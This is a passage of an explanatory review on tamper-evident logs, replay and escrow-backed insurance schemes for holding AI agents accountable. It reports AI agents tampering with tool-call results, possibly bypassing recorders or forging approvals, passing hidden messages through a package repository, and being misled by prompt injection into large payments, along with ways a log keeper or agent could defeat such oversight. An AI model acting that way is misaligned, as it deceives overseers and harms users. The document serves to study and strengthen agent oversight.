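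1. 15:38: opened the client's file.
2. 15:40: sent the file to the newspaper.
3. 15:41: reported that the task was finished.

The logging software computes each hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, \text{entry}_n),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Say the three hashes are 7a, c4 and 19. (Real ones are much longer.) The software stores each hash beside its entry.

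An employee of the provider then changes "the newspaper" in entry 2 to "Alice". An auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 7a for entry 1 but gets e5 for entry 2, where the stored hash is c4, so entry 2 fails the check. If the employee has also replaced c4 with e5, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because hashing it with e5 doesn't give its stored hash, 19.

The employee can get around this by recomputing the third hash too, so that every entry matches its hash. A hash chain therefore protects against someone who controls the whole log only if the provider has already sent the latest hash to an outsider. If the client's lawyer received the hash 19 at 15:42, the altered log will not match it. The lawyer needs to keep only the most recent hash, because it depends on every earlier entry. The provider should also sign the hash so that the lawyer can prove where it came from. Hua and colleagues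 make payouts to victims depend on such signed hashes.

A provider that sends a hash once a day can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last hash. It can also keep two versions of the log and send the lawyer a hash from one and a regulator a hash from the other. Each will find a consistent log, and they will discover the trick only if they compare hashes. Publishing the hash where everyone sees the same one, for example on a blockchain, makes this much harder.

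### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To prove with a hash chain that entry 2 is genuine, the provider must also hand over every later entry, because the auditor needs them to compute the latest hash. Those entries may concern the law firm's other clients. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) avoids this disclosure by arranging the hashes in a tree.

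transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the idea with a log of four records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), then hashes those two results together. This leaves a single hash at the top, which the provider publishes. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the provider hands over record 2, the hash of record 1, and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with the other two hashes in order, and checks that the answer is the published one. The other three records stay private, provided that nobody can guess their contents and test the guess.

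Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's proof was about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other machines did the signing.

A tree also makes it easy to show that a log has only grown. If the log goes from four entries to eight, the old top hash becomes the hash of the new tree's left half. The provider supplies the hash of the right half. If an auditor combines the two and gets the new top hash, the auditor knows that the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes.

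### A recorder anchored to a blockchain

Agents can tamper with records too, as some did during the Hugging Face break-in. Partly in response, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes an event recorder that keeps its evidence out of the agents' reach. The recorder logs messages between agents, requests for human approval and the answers, and tool calls with their parameters and results.

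The recorder first converts each event to a standard format, because two programs might write the same event with its fields in a different order, which would produce different hashes even though nobody had changed anything. It then hashes the event and anchors the hash by placing it on a blockchain. The event stays in the company's own storage. In a later dispute, an auditor hashes the stored event again and compares the result with the anchored hash.

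Brömme would anchor only some events separately. A payment or a change of permissions might need its own immediate entry, while routine messages could go into a tree whose top hash the recorder anchors at intervals. This saves money and exposes less private information, but somebody has to decide beforehand which events get their own entry.

An anchored hash shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not when the recorded event happened. The order of hashes on a blockchain may also depend on fees and network delays. Suppose an analyst has to approve a change to a company's cloud settings before an agent makes it. If the hashes of the approval and the change arrive together, an auditor can't tell from the blockchain whether the approval came first. Brömme therefore recommends a separate component, the evidence controller, which numbers the events and links them in a hash chain before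 anchoring them.

That moves much of the trust to the controller and the software that feeds it. An attacker who controls either one can discard the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, and the hash will still be valid. Brömme suggests hardware-protected keys and splitting the signing key among several parties, but warns that splitting it achieves little if all the shares are stored in the same compromised system. The design also assumes that the agents can't interfere with the blockchain. Brömme presents only an architecture and has not tested its speed or security.

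### A log on the owner's own computer

When people run agents on their own computers, there may be no provider keeping a log. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that these users are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what their agents do, and presents PunkGo, a working program to produce one. Zhang calls PunkGo a kernel, though it runs as an ordinary program rather than inside the operating system.

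An agent submits each action to the kernel, specifying the target and whether the action is to read, create, change or run it. The kernel checks the agent's permissions and its budget, which limits how much it can do. It then adds an entry to a tree log and returns a receipt. The entry includes the agent, the action, the target, the details with their hash, and the time. The owner can require human approval for some actions, and the kernel logs both the approval request and the answer.

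Zhang measured the overhead on a desktop computer. Logging took a median of 0.7 milliseconds for a read and about 1.3 milliseconds for any other action. The kernel handled around 400 actions a second, which is ample for one person's agents. A proof that one entry belonged to a log of 10,000 was 448 bytes long and took 19 milliseconds. But the time grew with the log, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the software reloads all the stored hashes after each action.

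The design treats agents as untrustworthy but assumes that the kernel's code and the hardware work correctly. It offers no defence against anyone with full administrative control of the computer, who could stop the kernel, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. The owner usually has that control, so the log may help an owner who suspects an agent, but a stranger harmed by the agent has less reason to believe it. Publishing the top hash regularly would make such changes easier to detect. The kernel can export signed hashes for this purpose, but Zhang has not built a way to publish them.

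The kernel doesn't guarantee a complete record, because it doesn't confine the agent, which could act without reporting anything. The agent runs programs itself and then reports the results. The kernel checks that each report has the right format, but not that it is true.

Zhang's guarantee of completeness covers only actions that an agent submits and that pass the kernel's checks. In one test, the kernel logged all 15 permitted actions but kept no record of five attempts to change protected parts of the system, which an investigator would probably want to know about. Zhang answers that repeated attempts use up an agent's budget, but in the sequence Zhang describes, the kernel rejects a forbidden action before it deducts anything from the budget. An optional extension can log rejections.

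### Checking behaviour by running the program again

An auditor with an accurate log must still decide whether the program behaved as it should. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) automates that decision for ordinary software by running the program again on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. It is designed for networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another.

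Each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. Every message carries a signed hash from the sender's log, and the receiver must reply with a signed hash from its own. Each side then has proof that the other logged the message. Other computers, called witnesses, collect these hashes and regularly request each computer's log. If a computer's signed hashes don't all belong to one chain, it has altered its log or kept two versions. The witnesses then feed the recorded inputs to a trusted copy of the program.

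One of their examples is a server that has 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 8 units to one client and then 5 to another before the first client has returned any. Given the same requests, the trusted copy would have made the second client wait. This mismatch and the signed log together prove that the server misbehaved, and anyone can check the proof.

The system guarantees that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest one, every honest computer will eventually have proof against one of the computers at fault, or will keep suspecting it because it refuses to answer. No honest computer can produce a false proof against another. But Haeberlen and colleagues assume that every dishonest computer has at least one honest witness. If up to 100 computers in a network of 1,000 may be dishonest, every computer needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one is honest. By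 their formula, five are enough if we accept a 1% risk that some computer has only dishonest witnesses.

They also assume the program is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Otherwise a computer that ran the program correctly could fail the comparison by chance.

### Replaying a language model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If an auditor replays the email assistant's session and the model writes to Alice instead of the newspaper, that doesn't prove that anyone forged the log, since the model might do either on different runs.

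The provider can record the seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, or set the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token, but the output may still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect the calculation. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cautions that even a fixed seed, zero temperature and one request at a time don't guarantee identical outputs.

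Engineers can remove much of this variation, but doing so slows the model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but the basic version of its method processed about 61.5% fewer tokens per second. Another project, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so the overhead is roughly proportional to their share.

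So exact replay looks feasible for someone who has the model's weights, the same serving software and the recorded settings, though an outsider rarely has these for a closed model. Replay could expose a forged transcript or a substituted model, but it couldn't identify a bad decision by the genuine model. In PeerReview, the trusted copy of the program defines correct behaviour, but the only available copy of a language model is the model itself. If the genuine model emailed the file to the newspaper, a perfect replay would produce the same email and match the log.

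A more practical approach is to treat the model's text as a recorded input and replay only the harness, which is mostly ordinary code. The auditor could then check whether the harness compared every recipient with the permitted list, but would have to trust the model's text. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a similar problem with a faulty weather station that records a light breeze as a heavy gale. Replaying the station's software doesn't reveal the error, but comparing its reports with those of a nearby station might.

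### False entries, missing entries and unread logs

The weather station's log could be wrong even if nobody had tampered with it. A hash can reveal changes made to an entry after the hash was computed, but not whether the entry was true in the first place. A signature at least shows who is responsible for the entry. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that a person who lets a halted agent resume should sign the decision together with a hash of the trace so far. The signature ties that person to a specific decision about a specific trace, but the decision may still be a bad one.

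An auditor can't use hashes to detect an action that nobody logged, so the auditor also needs a second party's records, which PeerReview provides. If the newspaper's mail server accepted only messages that came with a signed hash from the sender's log, the assistant couldn't email the newspaper without leaving a record. This would work only if mail servers generally adopted the rule, and it wouldn't cover actions that involve no honest second party, such as deleting a file.

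Someone also has to check the hashes. Crosby and Wallach point out that the keeper of a log can freely change the entries behind any hash it knows nobody will ever check. Auditors can check a random sample instead of every hash. If they check a random tenth of the published hashes, a keeper whose tampering would show up in 50 of them has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). These checks detect changes to the log, but somebody still has to read the entries to find out whether an agent did something harmful.

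### What an auditor needs to find in a log

*Auditable Agents*, a position paper by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), argues that an agent can be accountable only if its records let an auditor reach a verdict. It calls for evidence of what the agent did, in what context, whether this broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy.

Their example also concerns an email that disclosed too much. A log might record the database query and the email but omit that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, and that the agent then changed the text, tried again and obtained human approval. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get round the rule. Similarly, if one agent gives a task to another and the log records only the second, an auditor may be unable to tell who was responsible.

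A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the email assistant's log doesn't record recipients, nobody can tell from it whether the assistant kept to its list, however long the log is. Nian and colleagues treat this as a separate outcome, "undecidable", alongside "comply" and "violate". They limit their analysis to rules that a program can check. This excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to judge what could identify her.

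To show that keeping good records is practical, Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run, whereas Zhang's kernel waits for the agent to report what it did. Aegis produced signed, hash-chained records and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks that its developers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the tools behind all their evidence and haven't carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

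Their evidence that current agents fall short is less direct. A scan of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Insecure software probably keeps unreliable records, but the scan didn't examine the records themselves.

### Full logs and privacy

A log that could settle the dispute over the client's file might have to include the file, the law firm's instructions and the assistant's other correspondence. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and mention redaction and encryption, but don't establish how much an organisation can hide before the log stops being useful as evidence.

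Brömme proposes keeping only hashes on a blockchain. This avoids publishing the records, but the company still has to store them. If it deletes an original, the hash proves only that some record once existed. Tree logs allow more selective disclosure, because the company can prove that the log contains the entry about one client's email without showing an auditor the entries about other clients.

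Erasing personal data is awkward in a log designed to prevent deletion. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when that person's data must be erased. The tree would remain intact because its hashes cover the encrypted text, but nobody could read the entries. PunkGo doesn't do this yet. Zhang also argues that an owner who logs agents at home is usually processing their own data and falls outside most data protection law. But an assistant's log will often contain other people's emails, and a law firm can't rely on a household exemption.

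Crosby and Wallach offer a way to delete entries under rules that everyone has agreed on beforehand. Each entry carries a label, such as "important" or "routine", and the tree's hashes cover the labels too. The provider can then delete old routine entries and prove that it removed none labelled important. Whoever makes the entry has to choose the label, though, and an email that looks routine at the time may later become the main evidence in a lawsuit.

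## Verifiable agent insurance: deposits paid out on the evidence of a log

A tamper-evident log can prove that the email assistant wrote to the newspaper, but proof alone doesn't compensate the user. Hua and colleagues connect the log to a deposit in a system they call verifiable agent insurance (VAI). The provider writes its promise as a rule that a program can check and deposits money to back it. If the log shows a breach, an escrow program on a blockchain pays the user from the deposit. Their working version runs on Base, a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum. Despite the name, VAI is an escrowed deposit rather than ordinary insurance, because nobody charges a premium or takes over the provider's risk.

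### Registering the promise

The provider chooses a rule from a catalogue of five types. These rules forbid destructive actions without permission, actions outside a set scope, payments to unapproved merchants or above a cap, sending data to recipients outside a list, and exceeding a limit on total actions or spending. For the email assistant, the provider chooses the rule on recipients and fills in its parameters: the name of the email tool, the field that holds the recipient, and a list containing only Alice.

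The rule is a deterministic function $\phi(T;\theta)$ of the trace $T$ and parameters $\theta$. It returns either "satisfied" or "violated", so nobody has to judge whether the email was a serious breach.

The provider also sets a payout $p$ and deposits a reserve $R$ of at least $p$. Hua and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 ether payout and a 1 ether reserve. At the exchange rate implied by their fee figures, that payout is worth roughly $240. The payout is fixed, so the firm would receive the same amount whether the agent misdirected a lunch invitation or a client's confidential file.

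The escrow program stores the payout and the hashes of the rule and its parameters, so the provider has to register a new promise to change any of them.

### Recording the session

When the law firm starts a session, the recording software creates a pair of keys for it. The provider registers the public key on the blockchain together with the firm's payout address. If this fails, the software won't run any action that the promise covers.

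After each tool call, the software logs the tool, its arguments, the result and the time. If the harness asks for permission, the software also logs who gave it and for exactly which call. A partner's approval of one email to Alice doesn't cover a changed message or a second email.

The trace stays with the provider because it may contain private data. After every record, the software hashes the whole trace so far, signs the hash together with the session number and the number of records, and sends this checkpoint to the firm. Like the latest hash in a hash chain, the checkpoint reveals any later change to the records it covers. The software also puts checkpoints on the blockchain, by default after ten new records or 30 seconds, to protect users who don't keep their own. At the end of the session, it commits a hash of the complete trace.

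### Filing a claim

Once the firm discovers the email, it files a challenge that names the session and the promise and includes its newest checkpoint. It must also put down its own bond, because otherwise users could file baseless claims at no risk, hoping the provider would fail to answer some.

The provider has three days to send the trace and the parameters to the verifier, which in the prototype is an independent party that both sides trust. The verifier recomputes the hashes and compares them with the blockchain and the firm's checkpoint. If they match, it runs the rule on the trace and sends its verdict to the escrow program.

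| What the verifier finds | Payout | The user's bond |
|---|---|---|
| The trace matches and the rule was violated | Goes to the user | Returns to the user |
| The trace matches and the rule was satisfied | Stays in the reserve | Goes to the provider |
| The trace is missing after three days or fails to match | Goes to the user | Returns to the user |
| The verifier reaches no verdict | Stays in the reserve | The user can take it back after ten days and file again |

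Under these rules, a provider whose agent has misbehaved gains nothing by deliberately losing the log, because missing evidence costs it the same as a proven violation. That is a large improvement for the firm, which would normally have to get the log from the provider. But a payout doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong, since the provider may have lost the log in a disk failure.

The client whose file leaked gets nothing directly, because only a party that took part in the session and is registered as its claimant can make a claim. Here that is the law firm. The firm must claim within 30 days of the session's final commitment or the promise's retirement, whichever comes first. If the newspaper waits two months to publish, the firm may learn of the leak too late to claim.

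Hua and colleagues report 16 test challenges on the live network and detail 14. Six of the 14 challenged permitted actions, and the system rejected all six. The other eight challenged actions outside the permitted folder, actions without approval, or altered evidence, and the system paid out on all eight. The payout was a tiny fraction of a cent, and filing a claim cost over a hundred times as much. The tests show that the parts work together, but not how people would behave with real money at stake.

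### What the system takes on trust

VAI relies on the provider to install the recording software unmodified at every point where the agent can call a tool or get permission, but not to keep the records honestly afterwards. This combination is slightly strange, because a provider willing to delete a record could also leave one tool unconnected. If the assistant sent the file through that tool, the verifier would find no violation, and the firm would lose its bond as well as its claim. Zhao and colleagues explain that one authenticated violation is enough to contradict a claim such as "the assistant wrote only to Alice in March", even if other records are missing, but that supporting the claim also requires showing that the records include every email the assistant sent. VAI's "violated" verdict can therefore rest on a single record, but its "satisfied" verdict depends on a complete trace,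 and VAI assumes the trace is complete without checking. Zhao and colleagues, like Nian and colleagues, allow a third verdict of "undecidable" for such cases. VAI doesn't, and it gives the firm no way to submit the newspaper's copy of the email as evidence.

The verifier also has to be honest and prompt. The escrow program pays when the verifier approves a claim, so a corrupt verifier could reject good claims or help a friend empty the reserve. Hua and colleagues suggest that the provider and the verifier could instead prove cryptographically that they did their jobs correctly, which would even let the provider verify claims against itself, but they haven't built this. In *Insured Agents*, an earlier proposal for agents backed by collateral, Hu and Chen (2025) warn that agents' tasks vary so much that universal verification becomes brittle and tends towards centralisation. VAI reduces the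 brittleness by checking only a few types of rule, but it still depends on one central party for the verdict.

Finally, VAI assumes that the agent can't change its harness, bypass the recording software or forge a user's approval. This seems reasonable for an assistant with three or four simple tools, but less so for a capable agent that can run its own code. Hua and colleagues cite the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found agents altering what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An agent that could do this under VAI might put a false result into the trace before the software hashed it. Hua and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, as well as cases where an agent delegates a task to another agent that has no recording software.

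### The three benchmarks

Hua and colleagues ran VAI on records from three benchmarks to measure how many violations it could detect. One of them, *AgentDojo* (2024), tests the security of agents working in a simulated bank, office, chat system and travel agency while attackers hide instructions in the text the agents read. The original had 97 tasks and 629 security tests, and the later version used here has 949 combinations of a task and an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code decides whether an attack succeeded by checking, for example, whether money moved. VAI had to detect the successful attacks. Its promises listed permitted destinations for payments, emails and the like, taken from the structured data in each simulated account before the attack.

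In τ³-bench, agents serve the customers of an airline and a shop in 164 tasks. Hua and colleagues turned 30 of the two companies' rules into promises, such as a rule that customers may add checked bags but not remove them. The third benchmark, *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), uses imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services so that an agent's mistakes do no real damage. Hua and colleagues used a later version with 60 tasks and wrote promises for four rules, including one that an agent must read a document before giving an outsider access to it.

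AgentDojo's own checks supplied the labels for successful attacks. The other two benchmarks don't check every rule, so Hua and colleagues had to label 388 runs. Two people and three language models first labelled 30 runs from each benchmark. The researchers used a standard statistical method to estimate how reliable each labeller was. The three models then labelled the remaining runs, with their votes weighted by these estimates.

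The models' joint verdict matched the majority of the five labellers on 29 of 30 runs for τ³-bench and all 30 for ClawsBench. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the labellers were three models and two people, so the models formed the majority whenever they all agreed. At least one label was also wrong, because the models missed an unpaid baggage fee that VAI flagged.

### Two sets of totals

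In their abstract, Hua and colleagues report that VAI detects a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contain one, and in 79.8% when the harness keeps better records. They put the false-positive rate at 6.7%, or 7.4% with the better records. The detailed results in the same paper give different totals, and the paper doesn't explain why. Only the detailed results break the figures down by benchmark. Adding up the two models in AgentDojo and τ³-bench gives this:

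| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected | Detectable with better records | False alarms on other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 248 (58.1%) | 366 (85.7%) | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 265 | 46 (17.4%) | 209 (78.9%) | 0 of 63 |
| ClawsBench | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 of 56 |
| All | 696 | 294 (42.2%) | 578 (83.0%) | 18 of 313 (5.8%) |

We can infer little about any particular agent from either total. About three-fifths of the violating runs come from AgentDojo, whose attacks suit VAI well because many of them send money or data to a destination that a list can exclude. On the other two benchmarks together, VAI detected 46 of 269 violating runs, or 17.1%. ClawsBench contributed only four violations, which Hua and colleagues acknowledge is too few to establish a detection rate.

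The figure for τ³-bench is low because its agents often need a customer's consent before they change a booking, and the customer gives it in conversation. A person reading "yes, go ahead" can usually tell what the customer agreed to, but a program applying VAI's rules can't. If the harness showed the proposed change on a form and recorded the customer's answer, a program could compare the answer with the proposed change.

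The column for better records in the detailed results estimates how much such changes would help. A language model examined each missed violation and proposed the extra records that would have exposed it, and people reviewed its conclusions. Providers would still have to redesign their agents to produce those records. Hua and colleagues recommend that they do so, arguing that a provider is best placed to know what evidence its own rules need.

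The detection rates may also not carry over to stronger models. Hua and colleagues ran AgentDojo and τ³-bench with two fairly small open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which broke a rule in 68% and 94% of τ³-bench runs respectively. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules, and perhaps different ones.

### Running costs

Recording and committing the trace added less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call. In test sessions of 20 actions, the blockchain fees came to about half a cent or less, excluding the cost of registering the promise and opening the session. On average, it took about 12 seconds for a commitment on the blockchain to cover a record. The verifier checked a trace of 10,000 records in 0.2 seconds.

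Connecting VAI to a harness takes more work. Hua and colleagues wrote 216 lines of connecting code for Hermes and 462 for OpenClaw, two popular open-source harnesses, and changed several files inside each. They haven't estimated how much money a provider has to lock up in the reserve, which is likely to be its main expense.

### How large the payout must be

Suppose a provider gains $g$ from each violation it allows, for instance by saving on the checks that would have prevented it. Let $q$ be the chance that a user notices the violation and the verifier confirms it. The provider expects to lose money by allowing violations only if

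$$q \times p \ge g.$$

Hua and colleagues did not calculate the following figures, which apply this condition to a hypothetical provider. Suppose the provider could prevent 100 leaks a year by spending $100,000, so that $g$ is $1,000 per leak, and that users notice half the leaks. With the 63.6% detection rate from the abstract, $q = 0.5 \times 0.636 = 0.318$, and the payout has to be at least about $3,100. With the τ³-bench rate of 17.4%, $q = 0.5 \times 0.174 = 0.087$, and the payout has to be at least about $11,500.

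A provider should therefore set a separate payout for each promise. If all the assistant's email goes through one recorded tool, the verifier should confirm nearly every real breach of the recipient list, and $q$ depends mostly on whether the firm notices the breach. The verifier may confirm very few breaches of a promise to obtain consent first. Hua and colleagues give each promise its own payout but haven't worked out how to price it.

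A one-half chance that the firm notices the leak may also be too optimistic. The firm has to discover it on its own, and its signed checkpoints don't help, because a hash doesn't show who received an email.

Raising the payout makes up for a low $q$ but attracts people who provoke violations on purpose. Hua and colleagues accept this and would pay a user who tricked the agent with prompt injection, because an agent should keep its promises even under attack. Some companies similarly reward people who find security flaws, but they normally pay once for each flaw, whereas VAI pays once for each session and promise. Someone who found a reliable trick could collect $11,500 in session after session until the reserve was empty.

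### Paying for emails that users requested

When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most claims false. Suppose 1% of 1,000 sessions contain a violation and users claim on every session that VAI flags. At the abstract's rates, there would be about 6 true claims from the 10 bad sessions ($10 \times 0.636$) and 66 false ones from the 990 good sessions ($990 \times 0.067$). About eleven in twelve payouts would go to users whose agent had committed no violation. At the lower rates in the detailed results, the provider would pay about 4 true claims and 57 false ones.

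This could make the promise very expensive. If users claimed on only half the flagged sessions and the payout were $3,100, false claims would cost the provider about $100,000 per 1,000 sessions, compared with about $10,000 for genuine claims. The provider would have to charge around $100 a session to cover the false claims alone.

The actual rate depends heavily on how the provider writes the promise. In 15 of the 18 false alarms, the user had authorised a recipient only in ordinary language. For example, one user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The agent did so, and VAI flagged the email because her address wasn't on the list. Under the promise as written, he could claim a payout for an email he had asked for. A dishonest user could make such requests deliberately.

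A provider could avoid most of these claims by having the user add new recipients on a form. VAI raised no false alarms in 63 clean runs of τ³-bench, where the promises followed written company rules. But with only 63 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean nearly 50 false claims in the example above. The τ³-bench promises also missed most of the violations.

### Rules that a program cannot check

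VAI covers only objective policies, which are rules whose violation a program can compute from the trace, such as "Never send money to account 183509". It doesn't cover subjective policies such as "Never send money to people I don't like", which somebody has to interpret. The boundary depends partly on the harness, since consent is easy to check if the user clicks a button but hard to check if she gives it in conversation. In the detailed results, 118 of the 696 violating runs (17%) involved only violations that would need someone's judgment even with better records.

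VAI is best suited to payments. Hua and colleagues discuss nine real incidents, including one in which an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. In another, an attacker used a message in Morse code to get an AI-controlled wallet to send him about $150,000. A program could have checked either payment against a cap or a list of recipients without knowing why the agent made it. The victim would still have received only the fixed payout, which might have been a small part of the loss.

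Of the nine incidents, the paper says only MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh doesn't fit verifiable agent insurance (VAI). VAI could record the blog post but couldn't decide whether it was defamatory. The operator could have promised that the agent would publish nothing without approval, which a program can check, but a friendly unapproved post would break that promise just as a hostile one would. Any payout would also have gone to the registered user, not Shambaugh.

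Other cases fall outside VAI because the agent worked through a shell, a tool that runs whatever commands the agent types. In July 2026, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong folder location in a delete command and erased files from its user's home directory. VAI could have checked whether the user had approved that exact command, but the command alone wouldn't have shown which files it would delete or whether the user wanted them deleted.

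This limit affects many office agents. All the agents that Li and colleagues tested reached their imitation services by typing shell commands. Hua and colleagues had the benchmark services' logs as well as the agent's trace, but a provider may not be able to get equivalent logs from the companies that run its customers' email and calendars. Instead, the provider could give the agent a separate tool for each sensitive action. This would make the promise easier to enforce, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility of a shell.

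A list of permitted destinations also doesn't limit what the agent does there. OpenAI's agents once used an approved package repository to pass messages to one another, and a rule that allowed access to the repository would have allowed the messages too. Hua and colleagues suggest a promise that agents may only read from the repository.

VAI doesn't try to undo any of this damage. By contrast, *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar system, Recourse, in which providers must specify in advance how to repair the harm.

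### When the reserve runs out

The same reserve covers claims from all sessions. With 1 ether in the reserve and payouts of 0.1 ether, the provider can pay ten claims. If a faulty update makes the assistant email the wrong people in a thousand sessions, the other 990 users get nothing unless somebody adds money. The escrow program makes no partial payments and rejects new claims while the reserve is smaller than one payout.

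Hua and colleagues are inconsistent about whether filing a challenge sets aside money for its payout. The main text says it does, but the appendix says it doesn't and that other claims may use up the reserve first. The published procedure for settling claims matches the appendix. If the appendix is right, a firm could file a valid claim while the reserve was full and find it empty when the verdict arrived.

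An empty reserve also weakens deterrence. A provider that has deposited $10,000 can't lose more than that through VAI, so it couldn't back a promise of $11,500 per violation, and it could pay $3,100 per violation only three times. After the third payout, the next leak costs the provider nothing unless it chooses to add money. It may do so to avoid the embarrassment of a low public balance.

A provider could even empty the reserve by opening a session under another address, making its own agent break the promise, and claiming the payout. It would get the money back, minus a few cents in fees, leaving less in the reserve for customers with genuine claims. VAI's rules don't seem to prevent this, since they allow users to provoke violations and the provider registers the payout addresses. Checking who is behind each address would make this harder, but the provider could still ask a friend to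 pose as the customer.

The official way to withdraw the money is slower, because the provider has to retire the promise, wait 30 days and settle any open claims. During that time, anyone can see on the blockchain that the promise has ended. A law firm can look up the balance before it starts a session, but it can't reserve any of it for its own claim.

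## Escrow, collateral and repair: the Agentic Risk Standard and Recourse

VAI pays the same sum for a broken rule however much the user has lost. In April 2026 a separate group, Wenyue Hua and colleagues, proposed the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which is based on what the user could lose before anyone can check the agent's work. In a fee-only task, such as making a slide deck, the user risks only the fee. If the user also gives the agent money to exchange or invest, they may lose that money too, and ARS calls the task fund-involving.

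The distinction between fee-only tasks and tasks that involve the client's capital is not always clear. ARS treats a tax return as fee-only because the client hands over no capital. But Hua and colleagues warn that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits, and a refund of the fee would cover little of the resulting loss.

### A slide deck and a currency exchange

ARS has four roles. The requestor is the user or an assistant agent acting for them, and the business agent does the work. The underwriter covers losses on tasks that involve funds, and the evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreement. Each job goes through request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation before it closes.

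Suppose a woman orders a slide deck for $20. She and the business agent negotiate the terms, including how the evaluator will judge the slides, and both sign a hash of the final agreement. She puts the $20 in escrow, with no need for an underwriter, and the business agent submits the deck. If the evaluator passes it, the business agent gets the $20. Otherwise, she gets it back.

Hua and colleagues illustrate a fund-involving task with Andy, who wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. He offers a fee of $0.50, the business agent asks for $2, and he agrees and puts $2 in escrow. The business agent then asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter agrees for a premium of $0.20, if the business agent locks up $1 as collateral. Once Andy has paid the premium and the business agent has locked the collateral, either Andy or the underwriter can approve the release of the $10.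 If an assistant agent is acting for Andy, it has to sign too. The business agent exchanges the money through a bank and submits the receipt to the evaluator.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that misreads such a request, makes an unauthorised leveraged bet and loses everything. With Andy's figures, and a policy limit of at least $10, the outcomes would be:

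| Outcome | Andy | Business agent | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange succeeds | Pays $2.20 | Earns $2 | Earns $0.20 |
| The $10 is lost and the policy covers the cause | Loses $0.20 | Loses $1 | Loses $8.80 |
| The $10 is lost and the policy excludes the cause | Loses $10.20 | Earns nothing | Earns $0.20 |
| The $10 is lost and Andy had no cover | Loses $10 | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |

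The underwriter risks $9 to earn $0.20, so it breaks even if about one job in 45 loses everything. The $1 collateral is also too small to deter theft. A business agent that stole the $10 would forfeit the collateral and its $2 fee, but would still be $7 better off than if it had done the job. Deterring an agent that didn't value its future business would take at least $8 of collateral. The underwriter would therefore want to know who runs the business agent, so that it could sue them for the rest.

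The specification is unclear about what happens if the business agent refuses to lock the collateral. Andy can then go ahead at his own risk, but he has already paid the premium. One formula treats his cover as binding once he has paid, but according to the text he bears the full risk. The rules on refunding premiums apply only to cancelled jobs.

ARS leaves other protocols, such as AP2, to establish whether Andy authorised the exchange. It would add the escrow missing from AP2's first version, which is the version Hua and colleagues describe.

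Three of the paper's seven authors work for companies that build such systems. Two are at t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, and one is at Virtuals, whose protocol for commerce between agents already uses escrow. Chandler Fang, t54.ai's founder, told Lichtenberg that the paper was a first step.

### Five thousand simulated jobs

Hua and colleagues tested ARS on 5,000 simulated jobs involving funds, with simple formulas in place of the users, business agents and underwriter. The median job involved about $55. The chance of losing the money varied from job to job and averaged 15%.

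These figures are assumptions. Hua and colleagues say they did not try to match real-world rates, and little data on those rates was available. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that losses caused by agents are still not clearly assigned, priced or transferred. The simulation can show how the rules of ARS interact, but it can't show how much real users would lose.

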